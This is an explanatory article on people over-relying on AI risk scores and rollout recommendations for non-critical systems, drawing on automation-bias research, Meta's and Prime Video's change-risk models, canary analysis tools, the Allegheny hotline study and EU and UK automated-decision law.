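# Over-reliance on AI risk scores and rollout recommendations in non-critical systems

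## Risk scores, rollout recommendations and what over-reliance means

Many organisations use AI models to estimate how risky a decision is and to recommend whether to go ahead. Over-reliance on such a model means following its advice when the advice is wrong and one's own judgement was, or could have been, right. For example, an engineer has two minutes to approve a change to the internal tool that her colleagues use to book meeting rooms, and the model's recommendation is "low risk, release to everyone". If she approves a faulty change, a few people will turn up to double-booked rooms and her team will restore the old version by lunchtime.

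### Scores, thresholds and staged releases

A "low risk" label is based on a risk score, a number that a model gives to a case to show how likely a bad outcome is. Often the number is a percentile among comparable cases. Meta, which owns Facebook, scores every diff (a proposed code change submitted for review) this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a setting of "P5" lets through only the safest 5% of diffs, and "P50" lets through the safest half. A percentile only ranks cases against one another, so it doesn't measure absolute risk. If a team ranks only this week's changes and many of them are risky, the safest 5% may still include something that breaks.

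The cut-off, or threshold, is the score at which the organisation treats a case differently, for example by blocking it, sending it to a reviewer or approving it automatically. People choose the threshold, and departments at Meta can each set their own according to how much risk they will accept, so a diff that passes in one department might wait for a reviewer in another. The engineer with the booking tool sees only whether the change fell above or below a threshold that somebody chose.

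A rollout recommendation, such as "release to everyone", is advice on whether, how fast and to whom to release, expand, pause or withdraw a change or programme. It goes further than a risk score, because a low-risk change may still be worth releasing slowly. In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small share of users first (the canary group) and widen the release if measurements stay normal. Google's engineering chapter *Canarying Releases* includes evaluation in its definition of canarying, so a limited release that nobody measures would not qualify. Microsoft releases changes through widening "rings", starting with the team responsible for the service (Ring 0). A new build stays in each ring through several busy periods, such as workdays, before it moves to the next.

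A rollback returns a system to its state before a change. *Canary Release* describes a simple form in which engineers send users back to the old version while they fix the new one.

The same terms apply to decisions outside engineering. A shop might show a redesigned search page to 2% of its customers, watch sales and complaints for a week, and then extend the page to more customers or withdraw it. A retailer that gives goodwill vouchers to unhappy customers might score each claim for likely abuse, approve low-scoring claims automatically, and try the scheme in one region before the others. Closing the scheme would only partly roll it back, because the retailer would not recover the vouchers and a customer it wrongly refused may not return. Software rollbacks can also be incomplete. For example, restoring last week's code does not recall emails that this week's code has already sent.

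All of these are non-critical systems, whose failure does not directly threaten life, liberty or essential services and whose decisions people can usually undo. "Non-critical" is not a legal term, but the EU's AI Act does define high-risk AI systems and requires their providers to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this duty covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A room-booking tool falls well outside that category. Some programmes that look harmless to the organisation running them may fall within it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses extends to areas such as education, where a mistake can damage a person's rights without endangering anyone's life.

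### Advice and gates

When a score or recommendation is only advice, the engineer can decline it. A gate is software that compares the score with a threshold, then releases or blocks the change without her involvement. Meta runs a gate that adds qualifying diffs to the company's code without human review. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* describes machine learning that monitors a release in progress and can trigger an automatic stop or rollback.

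The difference matters because over-reliance, strictly speaking, requires a person who could have decided otherwise. When a gate decides, nobody judges the individual case, so any misplaced confidence belongs to the people who set the threshold or those who should be monitoring the measurements afterwards. The distinction is less clear in daily work. An engineer who approves every "low risk" change within seconds is in effect a gate, even though the approval log records a human decision. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. Two minutes may be enough to review a one-line fix to a booking tool, but probably not a change that touches twelve files.

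### Automation bias and its two errors

Psychologists were studying this problem in cockpits long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defined in *Automation*, a report for NASA, in terms that researchers still use. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

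An engineer can make both kinds of error when reviewing a change. She makes an error of commission if she approves a change labelled "low risk" even though the test log beside the label shows a failure. If she reads only the two files the tool highlights and misses a fault in another, the error is one of omission. Risk labels blur the distinction somewhat, since "low risk" is both advice and the absence of a warning. The distinction is still useful because the errors need different remedies. A more prominent test log might have prevented the first error but would not have prevented the second.

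Skitka's first experiment shows how better overall performance can hide such errors. She had 80 students perform a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. Overall, they gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the students without the aid. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18. On the six occasions when the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments, they followed it 3.92 times on average. The same rates shouldn't be expected in code review, which is very different from undergraduates watching gauges that reset after ten seconds. But there too, an aid could improve overall performance while introducing a new group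 of mistakes.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), cite evidence that automation bias also occurs in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and note that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Workload seems to matter too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure it, and that it sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An engineer checking a rollout recommendation two minutes before a meeting is in roughly that position.

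Hidden bias is a systematic skew in scores or recommendations that users cannot see from the output. Unlike automation bias, which concerns how people use advice, it is in the advice itself. For example, if one team reports its incidents carefully and another rarely does, a model trained on the incident records may rate the careful team's changes as riskier, and users cannot detect this from any single label.

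### Measuring reliance

Asking people how far they trust a system may not measure over-reliance, because reliance is behaviour and can differ from a person's attitude. The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still made errors by following it.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure based only on behaviour. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. (Designers also use this sequence as a safeguard. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think for themselves.) When the question has two possible answers and the first answer differs from the advice, one of the two must be right. The person then either keeps or changes the first answer, so there are four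 possible outcomes. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 invented decisions had each outcome.

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm | Under-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 12 |

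Under-reliance is the opposite fault to over-reliance: rejecting AI advice that is right in favour of a worse judgement of one's own. Schemmer and colleagues build two measures from the four outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm. In the example:

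- relative AI reliance = 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%
- relative self-reliance = 8 / (8 + 12) = 40%

Neither number is much use without the other, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

A manager would see accuracy rise by 8 cases, because the advice corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. Suppose that in the remaining 55 decisions the person and the AI agreed from the start, and that both were right in 45 of them. The person alone would have got 65 decisions right, the AI alone 70, and the two together 73. This meets Schemmer and colleagues' performance standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the pair to outperform both the person and the AI working separately. Yet the person followed wrong advice 12 times out of 20. A reviewer who could always tell good advice from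 bad would have got 90 decisions right, 17 more than the pair did, and over-reliance accounts for 12 of those 17.

The average also overstates the reviewer's contribution. Someone who copied the AI's answer every time would have scored 70, so the reviewer's careful work added only three cases. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe the same problem in employers' tests, where a candidate who forwards the assistant's reply may score as well as a skilled user. They call the success rate of such copying the "AI floor". *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, isolates the human contribution by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Here that ratio is 80% over 60%, or about 1.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the person could not tell right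 advice from wrong.

How often people agree with the AI is no better a guide. The reviewer in the example agrees with it in 87 decisions out of 100. With the same first answers and the same 87 agreements, the final score could have been anything from 57 to 83, depending on which advice the reviewer accepted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. Researchers still rely heavily on the simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, while ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance.

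The invented figure of 40% is plausible, since participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice in about 40% of trials. People can also err mainly by rejecting good advice. When Schemmer and colleagues asked volunteers to spot fake hotel reviews, most ignored advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers, so any single rate is a weak basis for predicting what an experienced engineer will do with her own team's code.

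### When the person and the AI agree from the start

The 55 decisions in which the first answer matched the advice appear in neither measure. If an engineer thinks a change is safe, then reads "low risk" and approves it, her behaviour doesn't show whether she relied on the label or on her own reading of the code. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore do not treat such cases as evidence of reliance. Under an older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person who starts wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied. That seems too harsh, since the AI did not change the person's answer. But leaving such cases out can miss over-reliance, because the label may have stopped the engineer from taking a second look that would have caught the fault.

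Repeated contact with an AI may influence even the answers people give before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues noticed this possible effect in an experiment in which 46 online volunteers sorted fictitious patients into cases of cold, influenza or dengue. The study was small and medical, but an engineer who has read several hundred risk labels may well have absorbed the model's tendencies, good and bad. The judgement she forms before seeing a new label would then be less independent than it looks.

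Most workplaces never reach this difficulty because they have no first answer to compare with the recommendation. The booking-tool engineer saw the recommendation before she had formed a view, so her company's approval log cannot show whether she over-relied on it. People who disagree about who should make such decisions therefore rely largely on evidence from experiments and from what happens after release. Some would keep a person in charge of each decision and treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. Others consider human approval a weak safeguard, because reviewers tend to follow the recommendation and then take the blame for it. Still others would let software release low-risk changes by itself wherever a rollback is quick and easy, and save reviewers' time for the rest.

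## How a change-risk score is built and turned into a release decision

Before the booking-tool engineer sees a "low risk" label, other people have chosen which past failures to count and where to set the cutoff for that label. Meta has described its Diff Risk Score (DRS) in enough detail to trace each of these choices.

### From past incidents to a score

DRS predicts whether a diff will cause what Meta calls a SEV (short for "site event"), an incident serious enough to need a formal review. Examples include a core feature failing with no workaround and an important fault in privacy or billing. Engineers investigate each SEV and record what triggered it, which is often a particular diff. Abreu, Murali and colleagues used those records in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) to label each past diff 1 if it had caused a SEV and 0 if it hadn't. These labels are unusually good because most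 earlier researchers had to guess from later bug fixes which change had caused a fault. However, a diff that caused a fault nobody reported is still labelled 0.

Only 1,981 of the 855,282 diffs in the training data (0.23%) had caused a SEV. A model could be right 99.77% of the time on such data by labeling every diff harmless, so the researchers resampled the training set until it held one harmful diff for every five harmless ones. They did not resample the test data, which contained 181,052 later diffs and 305 SEVs, a rate of 0.17%.

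Meta's existing model, a logistic regression, combined about a dozen measurements, such as how many files a diff touched, whether any of those files had been involved in an earlier SEV, and how many diffs the author had previously landed (added to the company's code). It had no access to the code itself, so it might flag a diff that only added comments to a file with a history of SEVs.

Abreu and colleagues started with the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a publicly available language model. They first trained it further on Meta's own code and past diffs, so that it learned how engineers change code as well as what finished code looks like. Then they fine-tuned it on the labelled examples. Each example contained a diff's title, test plan and changed lines, followed by the label, which the model learned to predict as the next token (the unit of text that a language model produces).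 To score a new diff, engineers supply the same information without the label and take the probability that the model assigns to "1". If it assigns 0.03 to "1" and 0.97 to "0", the score is 0.03.

That doesn't mean a 3% chance of an incident. Harmful diffs were about 70 times as common in the model's training data as in Meta's records, so its raw probabilities are likely to be too high. They are useful mainly for ranking diffs, which is one reason to express the score as a percentile. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but still takes its score from a single output token.

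### From a score to a threshold

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta sets the risk score above which a diff is stopped. If managers want to stop the riskiest 20% of diffs over a holiday, for example, engineers run the model over the past three to six months of diffs, find the score that 20% of them exceeded, and enter it in the gating tool. Because the threshold comes from past diffs, the gate will stop more than 20% if the holiday's diffs are riskier than usual.

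Stopping 10% of diffs at random would catch 10% of SEVs on average. DRS is meant to catch a much larger share of SEVs, Y%, by gating X% of diffs. The table shows what Abreu and colleagues found in 2024 at the three gating levels Meta was using: 5% for weekends, when few engineers are available to fix faults, 10% for intermediate periods, and 50% for the busiest times, such as Black Friday.

| Diffs gated | SEVs caught by chance | By logistic regression | By the language model before fine-tuning | By the language model after fine-tuning |
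|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 12.1% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 88.5% |

Without fine-tuning on the labels, the language model did worse than the much simpler regression. The extra training on diffs also helped, since a larger 34-billion-parameter model without it caught only 35.7% of SEVs at the 10% level, even after fine-tuning. At the 50% level, the best model beat the regression by less than four percentage points.

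"Caught" here means that the model would have flagged the diff, which might not have prevented the incident. When Meta's gate stops a diff, the engineer can wait until the sensitive period ends, or give a reason and ask to land it anyway. During the winter 2023 code freeze, the gate stopped 16% of diffs, and engineers landed more than a third of those after giving a reason. That proportion alone doesn't show whether they were right to overrule the model.

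Code freezes were the first big use of the score. Meta used to block all changes during sensitive periods, and later asked experts to name the risky parts of the code. Mockus and colleagues calculated that the experts' lists would have stopped 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of SEVs, whereas a statistical model that stopped the same number of diffs would have caught 60.8%. In the first winter with that model, engineers landed 42% more diffs than the winter before, and SEVs fell by 52%. These results are encouraging, but a comparison of two winters can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes at Meta.

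In August 2025, Meta reported that DRS had helped it eliminate major code freezes. During one sensitive period in 2024, its engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back. According to Adams and colleagues, about 20 features now use the score, including ones that choose code to tidy up, assess late additions to mobile releases and, in the RADAR system, automatically approve some low-risk diffs. A diff above the 95th percentile for risk triggers a warning and a block, which its author can bypass by giving a reason, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, in which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a trial of extra reviewers for risky changes.

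A ranking works well for warnings if many SEVs fall in the riskiest few per cent of diffs, and for automatic approval if few SEVs fall among the safest. In the 2024 test, the best model ranked 11.5% of SEVs in the safer half of diffs, which comes to about 35 SEVs among 90,000 diffs.

### Scoring the change without the developer

Amazon's video service, Prime Video, has a similar problem. It freezes all releases around big live sports matches, although only about 5% of its changes cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses only information about the change itself. It doesn't use the identity or experience of the person who wrote the change, or how often the same files have failed before.

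They did this partly because data about individual developers raises privacy concerns, and partly because new projects have no history to learn from and Prime Video reorganises its services so often that old records go stale. Meta's regression, by contrast, counted the author's previous diffs. Meta gave its language model only the title, test plan and code, but Abreu and colleagues also describe adding that model's score to the regression, alongside the author data.

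Kurup and colleagues began with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a change. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to identify the change responsible for each incident, and experts checked all the links from 2024. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 149 risky changes, to which they added 2,831 safe ones to match the 5% rate of risky changes. For a second test, they used 22,300 changes, with the same proportion of risky ones, from ApacheJIT, a public dataset drawn from 14 open-source projects.

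The model uses 28 features in three groups: the structure of the code (such as how deeply its conditions are nested), the size of the change (such as lines added and deleted), and the type and style of the change (such as whether it fixes a bug or breaks naming rules). Claude extracts most of the measurements, but the prediction comes from XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a change at 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 because they wanted people to review the flagged changes and thought missing a risky change was worse than flagging a safe one.

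On Prime Video's data, 93% of the changes the model flagged were risky (its precision), and it flagged 79% of all the risky changes (its recall). On ApacheJIT, precision was 69% and recall 88%. When the researchers gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few labelled examples and asked it to classify Prime Video's changes directly, recall was 78% but precision was only 16%, or more than five false alarms for every risky change it caught. This fits Meta's experience that a language model ranks risk well only after training on labelled incidents. Later models may narrow the gap, since Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, did better than its predecessor.

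The researchers also removed groups of features to see which mattered. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Features used | F1 on Prime Video's data |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.846 |
| All except code structure | 0.781 |
| All except size of change | 0.848 |
| All except type and style | 0.832 |
| Code structure only | 0.809 |
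| Size of change only | 0.565 |
| Type and style only | 0.743 |

The size of a change predicted risk poorly, and the model did no worse without it. A reviewer who relaxes because a diff is short may therefore be relying on a weak signal, since a one-line change to complex code can do more damage than a long change to simple code. This finding may not hold everywhere, because Mockus and colleagues found that the number of changed lines was among the strongest predictors at Meta.

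Prime Video's figures are much better than Meta's, but the two are hard to compare. Kurup and colleagues trained and tested the Prime Video model on only 149 risky changes. They also mixed older and newer changes when they split the data, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it had to predict. Meta's researchers tested only on later diffs, which is closer to real use. Prime Video had yet to try its model alongside live releases. The biggest difference is that Prime Video counts about one change in 20 as harmful and Meta about one in 500.

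### What a label tells the reviewer

To see the effect of that difference, suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, 50 of which would cause an incident. Its model flags the riskiest 10% and catches 60% of the harmful ones. These numbers are illustrative, although Adams and colleagues use the same detection rate to explain the goal of DRS.

| Label | Changes | Harmful changes | Share that is harmful |
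|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The 3% comes from multiplying the share of all changes that are harmful by the share of those that the model catches, then dividing by the share of changes that it flags:

0.005 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 0.03

Precision falls as harmful changes become rarer. In Meta's 2024 test, the best model would have flagged about 18,100 diffs at the 10% level and caught about 129 SEVs, so roughly one warning in 140 would have been justified. If Prime Video's model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on the 10,000 changes in the example, its precision would drop from 93% to about 54%.

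Most of the warnings look false to a reviewer. In the example, 97 out of 100 flagged changes would have been harmless, and someone who reviews 20 of them has a 54% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The warnings are still useful for deciding where to spend review time, because a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as one labelled low risk. But a reviewer who has seen only harmless flagged changes might reasonably conclude that the warnings are useless.

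The "low risk" label has the opposite problem, because it is nearly always right. A reviewer who approves 200 low-risk changes without reading them has a 64% chance of causing no incident. She may then conclude from experience that the label is safe to follow, even though 20 of the 50 harmful changes carry it. The label also adds less information than it seems to, since it only lowers the chance that a change is harmful from one in 200 to one in 450. Most of her confidence should come from how rare harmful changes are overall.

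For the same reason, a model's overall accuracy is a misleading figure to report to a manager. In the example, the model labels 9,010 of the 10,000 changes correctly, or 90.1%. A model that labeled every change low risk would be 99.5% accurate but would miss every change that causes a problem.

More information beside the score might help reviewers tell which warnings to take seriously. Meta's review screen lists reasons and suggested actions. It may say, for example, that the test plan is too short or that files in the same folder have caused SEVs before. But one listed reason is only that the language model "predicts high risk based on diff content", which repeats the warning without explaining it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the blocks of code the model weighted most heavily. In 54% of cases, the top two blocks included a line that had caused the outage, and together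 they made up about 26% of the diff. In the other 46%, a reviewer who read only those blocks would have missed the faulty code, which is the error of omission that Skitka described. Early feedback from engineers was mostly negative (48 of 55 responses), although the sample was small and self-selected. Some complained that test files and boilerplate were highlighted. Liu and colleagues also note that a highlight can mark code that lowered the risk score.

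The reasons on the screen can also mislead because a predictor of risk need not be a cause of it. Mockus and colleagues found that diffs with more reviewers had a higher predicted risk, probably because engineers ask for more reviews when they are already worried. An engineer who mistook the number of reviewers for a cause would try to reduce the risk by asking fewer people to check the code. Meta avoids this by choosing predictors that engineers can sensibly act on, and it loses little accuracy because so many of the measurements overlap.

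### What the score leaves out

Every label in Meta's training data is 0 or 1, so a SEV that annoys a few thousand people for ten minutes counts the same as one that disrupts payments for a day. A fault too small to become a SEV counts as no fault, and the double-booked meeting rooms would almost certainly be in this group. A "low risk" label from a model like DRS would therefore indicate that the booking-tool engineer's change is unlikely to cause a major outage, but it would be very weak evidence about whether the change would book rooms correctly.

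Ignoring the size of the harm can put changes in the wrong order. Suppose one change has a 3% chance of causing a fault that would take ten hours of staff time to repair, and another has a 0.22% chance of causing one that would take 2,000 hours. The expected losses are:

- flagged change: 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 hours
- low-risk change: 0.0022 × 2,000 = 4.4 hours

The change that the model labels low risk has an expected loss almost 15 times that of the other change. Meta allows for this partly by setting stricter thresholds at busy times, when any fault would affect more people. These thresholds adjust for the season but don't distinguish between changes made in the same season.

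The score also doesn't reflect who would be harmed. A fault that slows a page slightly for everyone might be as likely to cause an incident as one that locks out the few customers who use screen readers, but a team might reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

The score also doesn't measure whether a change is worth making. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only preventing SEVs, not business value or user feedback. A risky change may be worth releasing immediately if it fixes a serious security hole, while work on a feature that nobody uses may be a waste of time even if it is safe. Somebody has to weigh these factors before a risk score can become a rollout recommendation, and an organisation that releases changes based on the threshold alone is in effect treating them as irrelevant.

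### Comparing a canary group with a control group

A risk score is a forecast based on past changes. Once a release has started, engineers can measure what the change does by comparing the canary group with a control group that still runs the old version. Google gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If the canary group receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which someone watching the total could easily overlook. Comparing the two groups makes the fault obvious. It also accounts for outside influences such as a lunchtime rush, which slows both groups.

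Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes an open-source tool, developed with Netflix, that automates the comparison. Spinnaker, a software release system, uses Kayenta, and Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the steps. Kayenta collects the same metrics from both groups, such as response times and error counts. For each metric, a statistical test (the Mann-Whitney U test) checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than the other's. A metric fails only if the test shows with 98% confidence that the difference exceeds a small tolerance, and the difference is also larger than the team has said it will accept.

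The software then combines the results into a score out of 100. Suppose a team gives errors a weight of 60% and speed a weight of 40%. If all four error metrics pass, and four of the five speed metrics pass, the canary scores:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a "marginal" mark of 75, so this release is marginal. A pass can widen the release automatically, a fail can stop it, and a result in between can go to a person for approval. Teams can also mark a metric as critical, so that a serious failure on it alone reduces the whole score to zero.

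A pass means only that the test found no convincing difference between the old and new versions, so a person who sees only "pass" would not know about a measured slowdown. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the new version is 23% slower than the old one and the team's limit is 20%, but the release passes because the measurements vary too much to rule out chance.

Engineers want to stop a bad release early, so they check the results repeatedly. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found colleagues at Netflix doing this with tests designed to be used only once. Each extra check is another chance to mistake random variation for a fault, so false alarms become more common. They developed tests that keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often engineers check, so a release can be stopped as soon as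 the evidence is strong enough. Their tests also compare the full range of values instead of just the average. If the slowest videos take much longer to start for viewers with poor connections, but most videos start as quickly as before, the average may barely change.

The same approach works outside engineering if the two groups are alike. A shop that shows its redesigned search page to a random 2% of customers can compare their purchases with everyone else's. A retailer that tries a voucher scheme in one region has a weaker comparison, because customers there may differ from customers elsewhere. When engineers replace a machine-learning model because the incoming data has changed, the data may keep changing during the test. This problem has had little formal study, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026).

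Google's own system gives people less to interpret because it normally returns only PASS or FAIL. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how it evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day by checking whether the canary was "meaningfully worse" than the control. A single failed check is enough to fail a release. The designers left out any measure of confidence because they wanted to make the decision in one place instead of having each release tool set its own cut-off.

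The design also had to account for what engineers do after a FAIL. The service learns what is normal for each system so that it can stop flagging changes that are unusual but intended. If an engineer assumes the verdict is mistaken and keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and lets the release through.

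## The case for keeping a person as the decision-maker

A "low risk" label or a passed canary test reflects only what somebody chose to measure. Suppose the booking-tool engineer knows that the whole company will be reserving rooms this afternoon for its annual conference, and the model has no data about it. Her change is no more likely to fail than it was yesterday, but a failure would affect far more people, so she might sensibly wait until tomorrow. People who want her to keep the decision argue that cases like this are common, and that the relevant knowledge is spread across too many people and inboxes for a model's designers to collect.

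They also point out that somebody has to weigh what the score omits, such as whether the change is worth making and who would suffer if it failed. If the engineer holds the release, her colleagues can ask her why, check that there really is a conference, and disagree about whether it matters. They can't argue with a risk score in the same way. Someone who loses out, such as a customer refused a goodwill voucher, can also appeal to a person who is able to reconsider. Many people want that option. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults worried that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. The survey asked about important decisions, though, and people may care much less who decides on a voucher.

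Some of these benefits don't require a person to make every decision. A team can make most value judgments once, when it sets the threshold, and a company can automate the first decision and let people appeal to a human. But only someone looking at a case can add knowledge specific to it. The argument for human approval of every release therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers use what they know to catch wrong scores.

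### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned a family's administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case. If the removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

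The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They excluded calls the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases. This left 11,802 reports.

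| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also often investigated when the displayed score was too low. Among cases that the tool should have labelled mandatory, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

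The decisions to investigate families whose scores were too low appear to have been good. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers offered services to more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They mostly treated these scores as they treated accurate ones, except at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory. They may have had other grounds for investigating some of those families, so the 57% isn't a rate of over-reliance.

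Whether a person catches an error also depends on what kind it is. The Allegheny fault corrupted data, but workers could still see the correct data in the county's own records, so they had a fair chance of noticing. The equivalent in software would be a model that finds no past incidents for a file when the engineer remembers three. It would be harder to notice that a model had weighed correct data badly.

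Low-stakes work may not produce the same results. The call workers had learned to make these decisions without a score, and they had time to look at the underlying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would do as well. The workers also knew that a mistake could leave a child in danger, which may be why they corrected low scores more readily than high ones. The booking-tool engineer has two minutes, may never have judged a change without a label, and has little to lose if she is wrong. She would be closer to the call workers' position if her company showed her the file's incident history and gave her time to read it.

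A reviewer who is free to overrule a score can also do so out of prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. They found no comparable pattern in Allegheny. Investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, and the rate didn't appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

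### What the law counts as human involvement

Several laws are now intended to distinguish a person who makes a decision from one who only signs it. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system). As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It also contains the duty on awareness of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and to support them. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an organisation needs to check which already apply to it.

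The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about individuals, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.

Article 22 can apply to a company that only supplies scores, even if its customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union established this on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. Banks used the scores to decide whether to lend, and the Court noted that too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It ruled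 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. That wording sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The German court that had referred the case still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring. The Court's attention to what lenders did with the scores matters for anyone designing a review process. A log of human approvals would be poor evidence of human decisions if the approvals almost always matched the score.

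The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data. When they do, they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review on request. These safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

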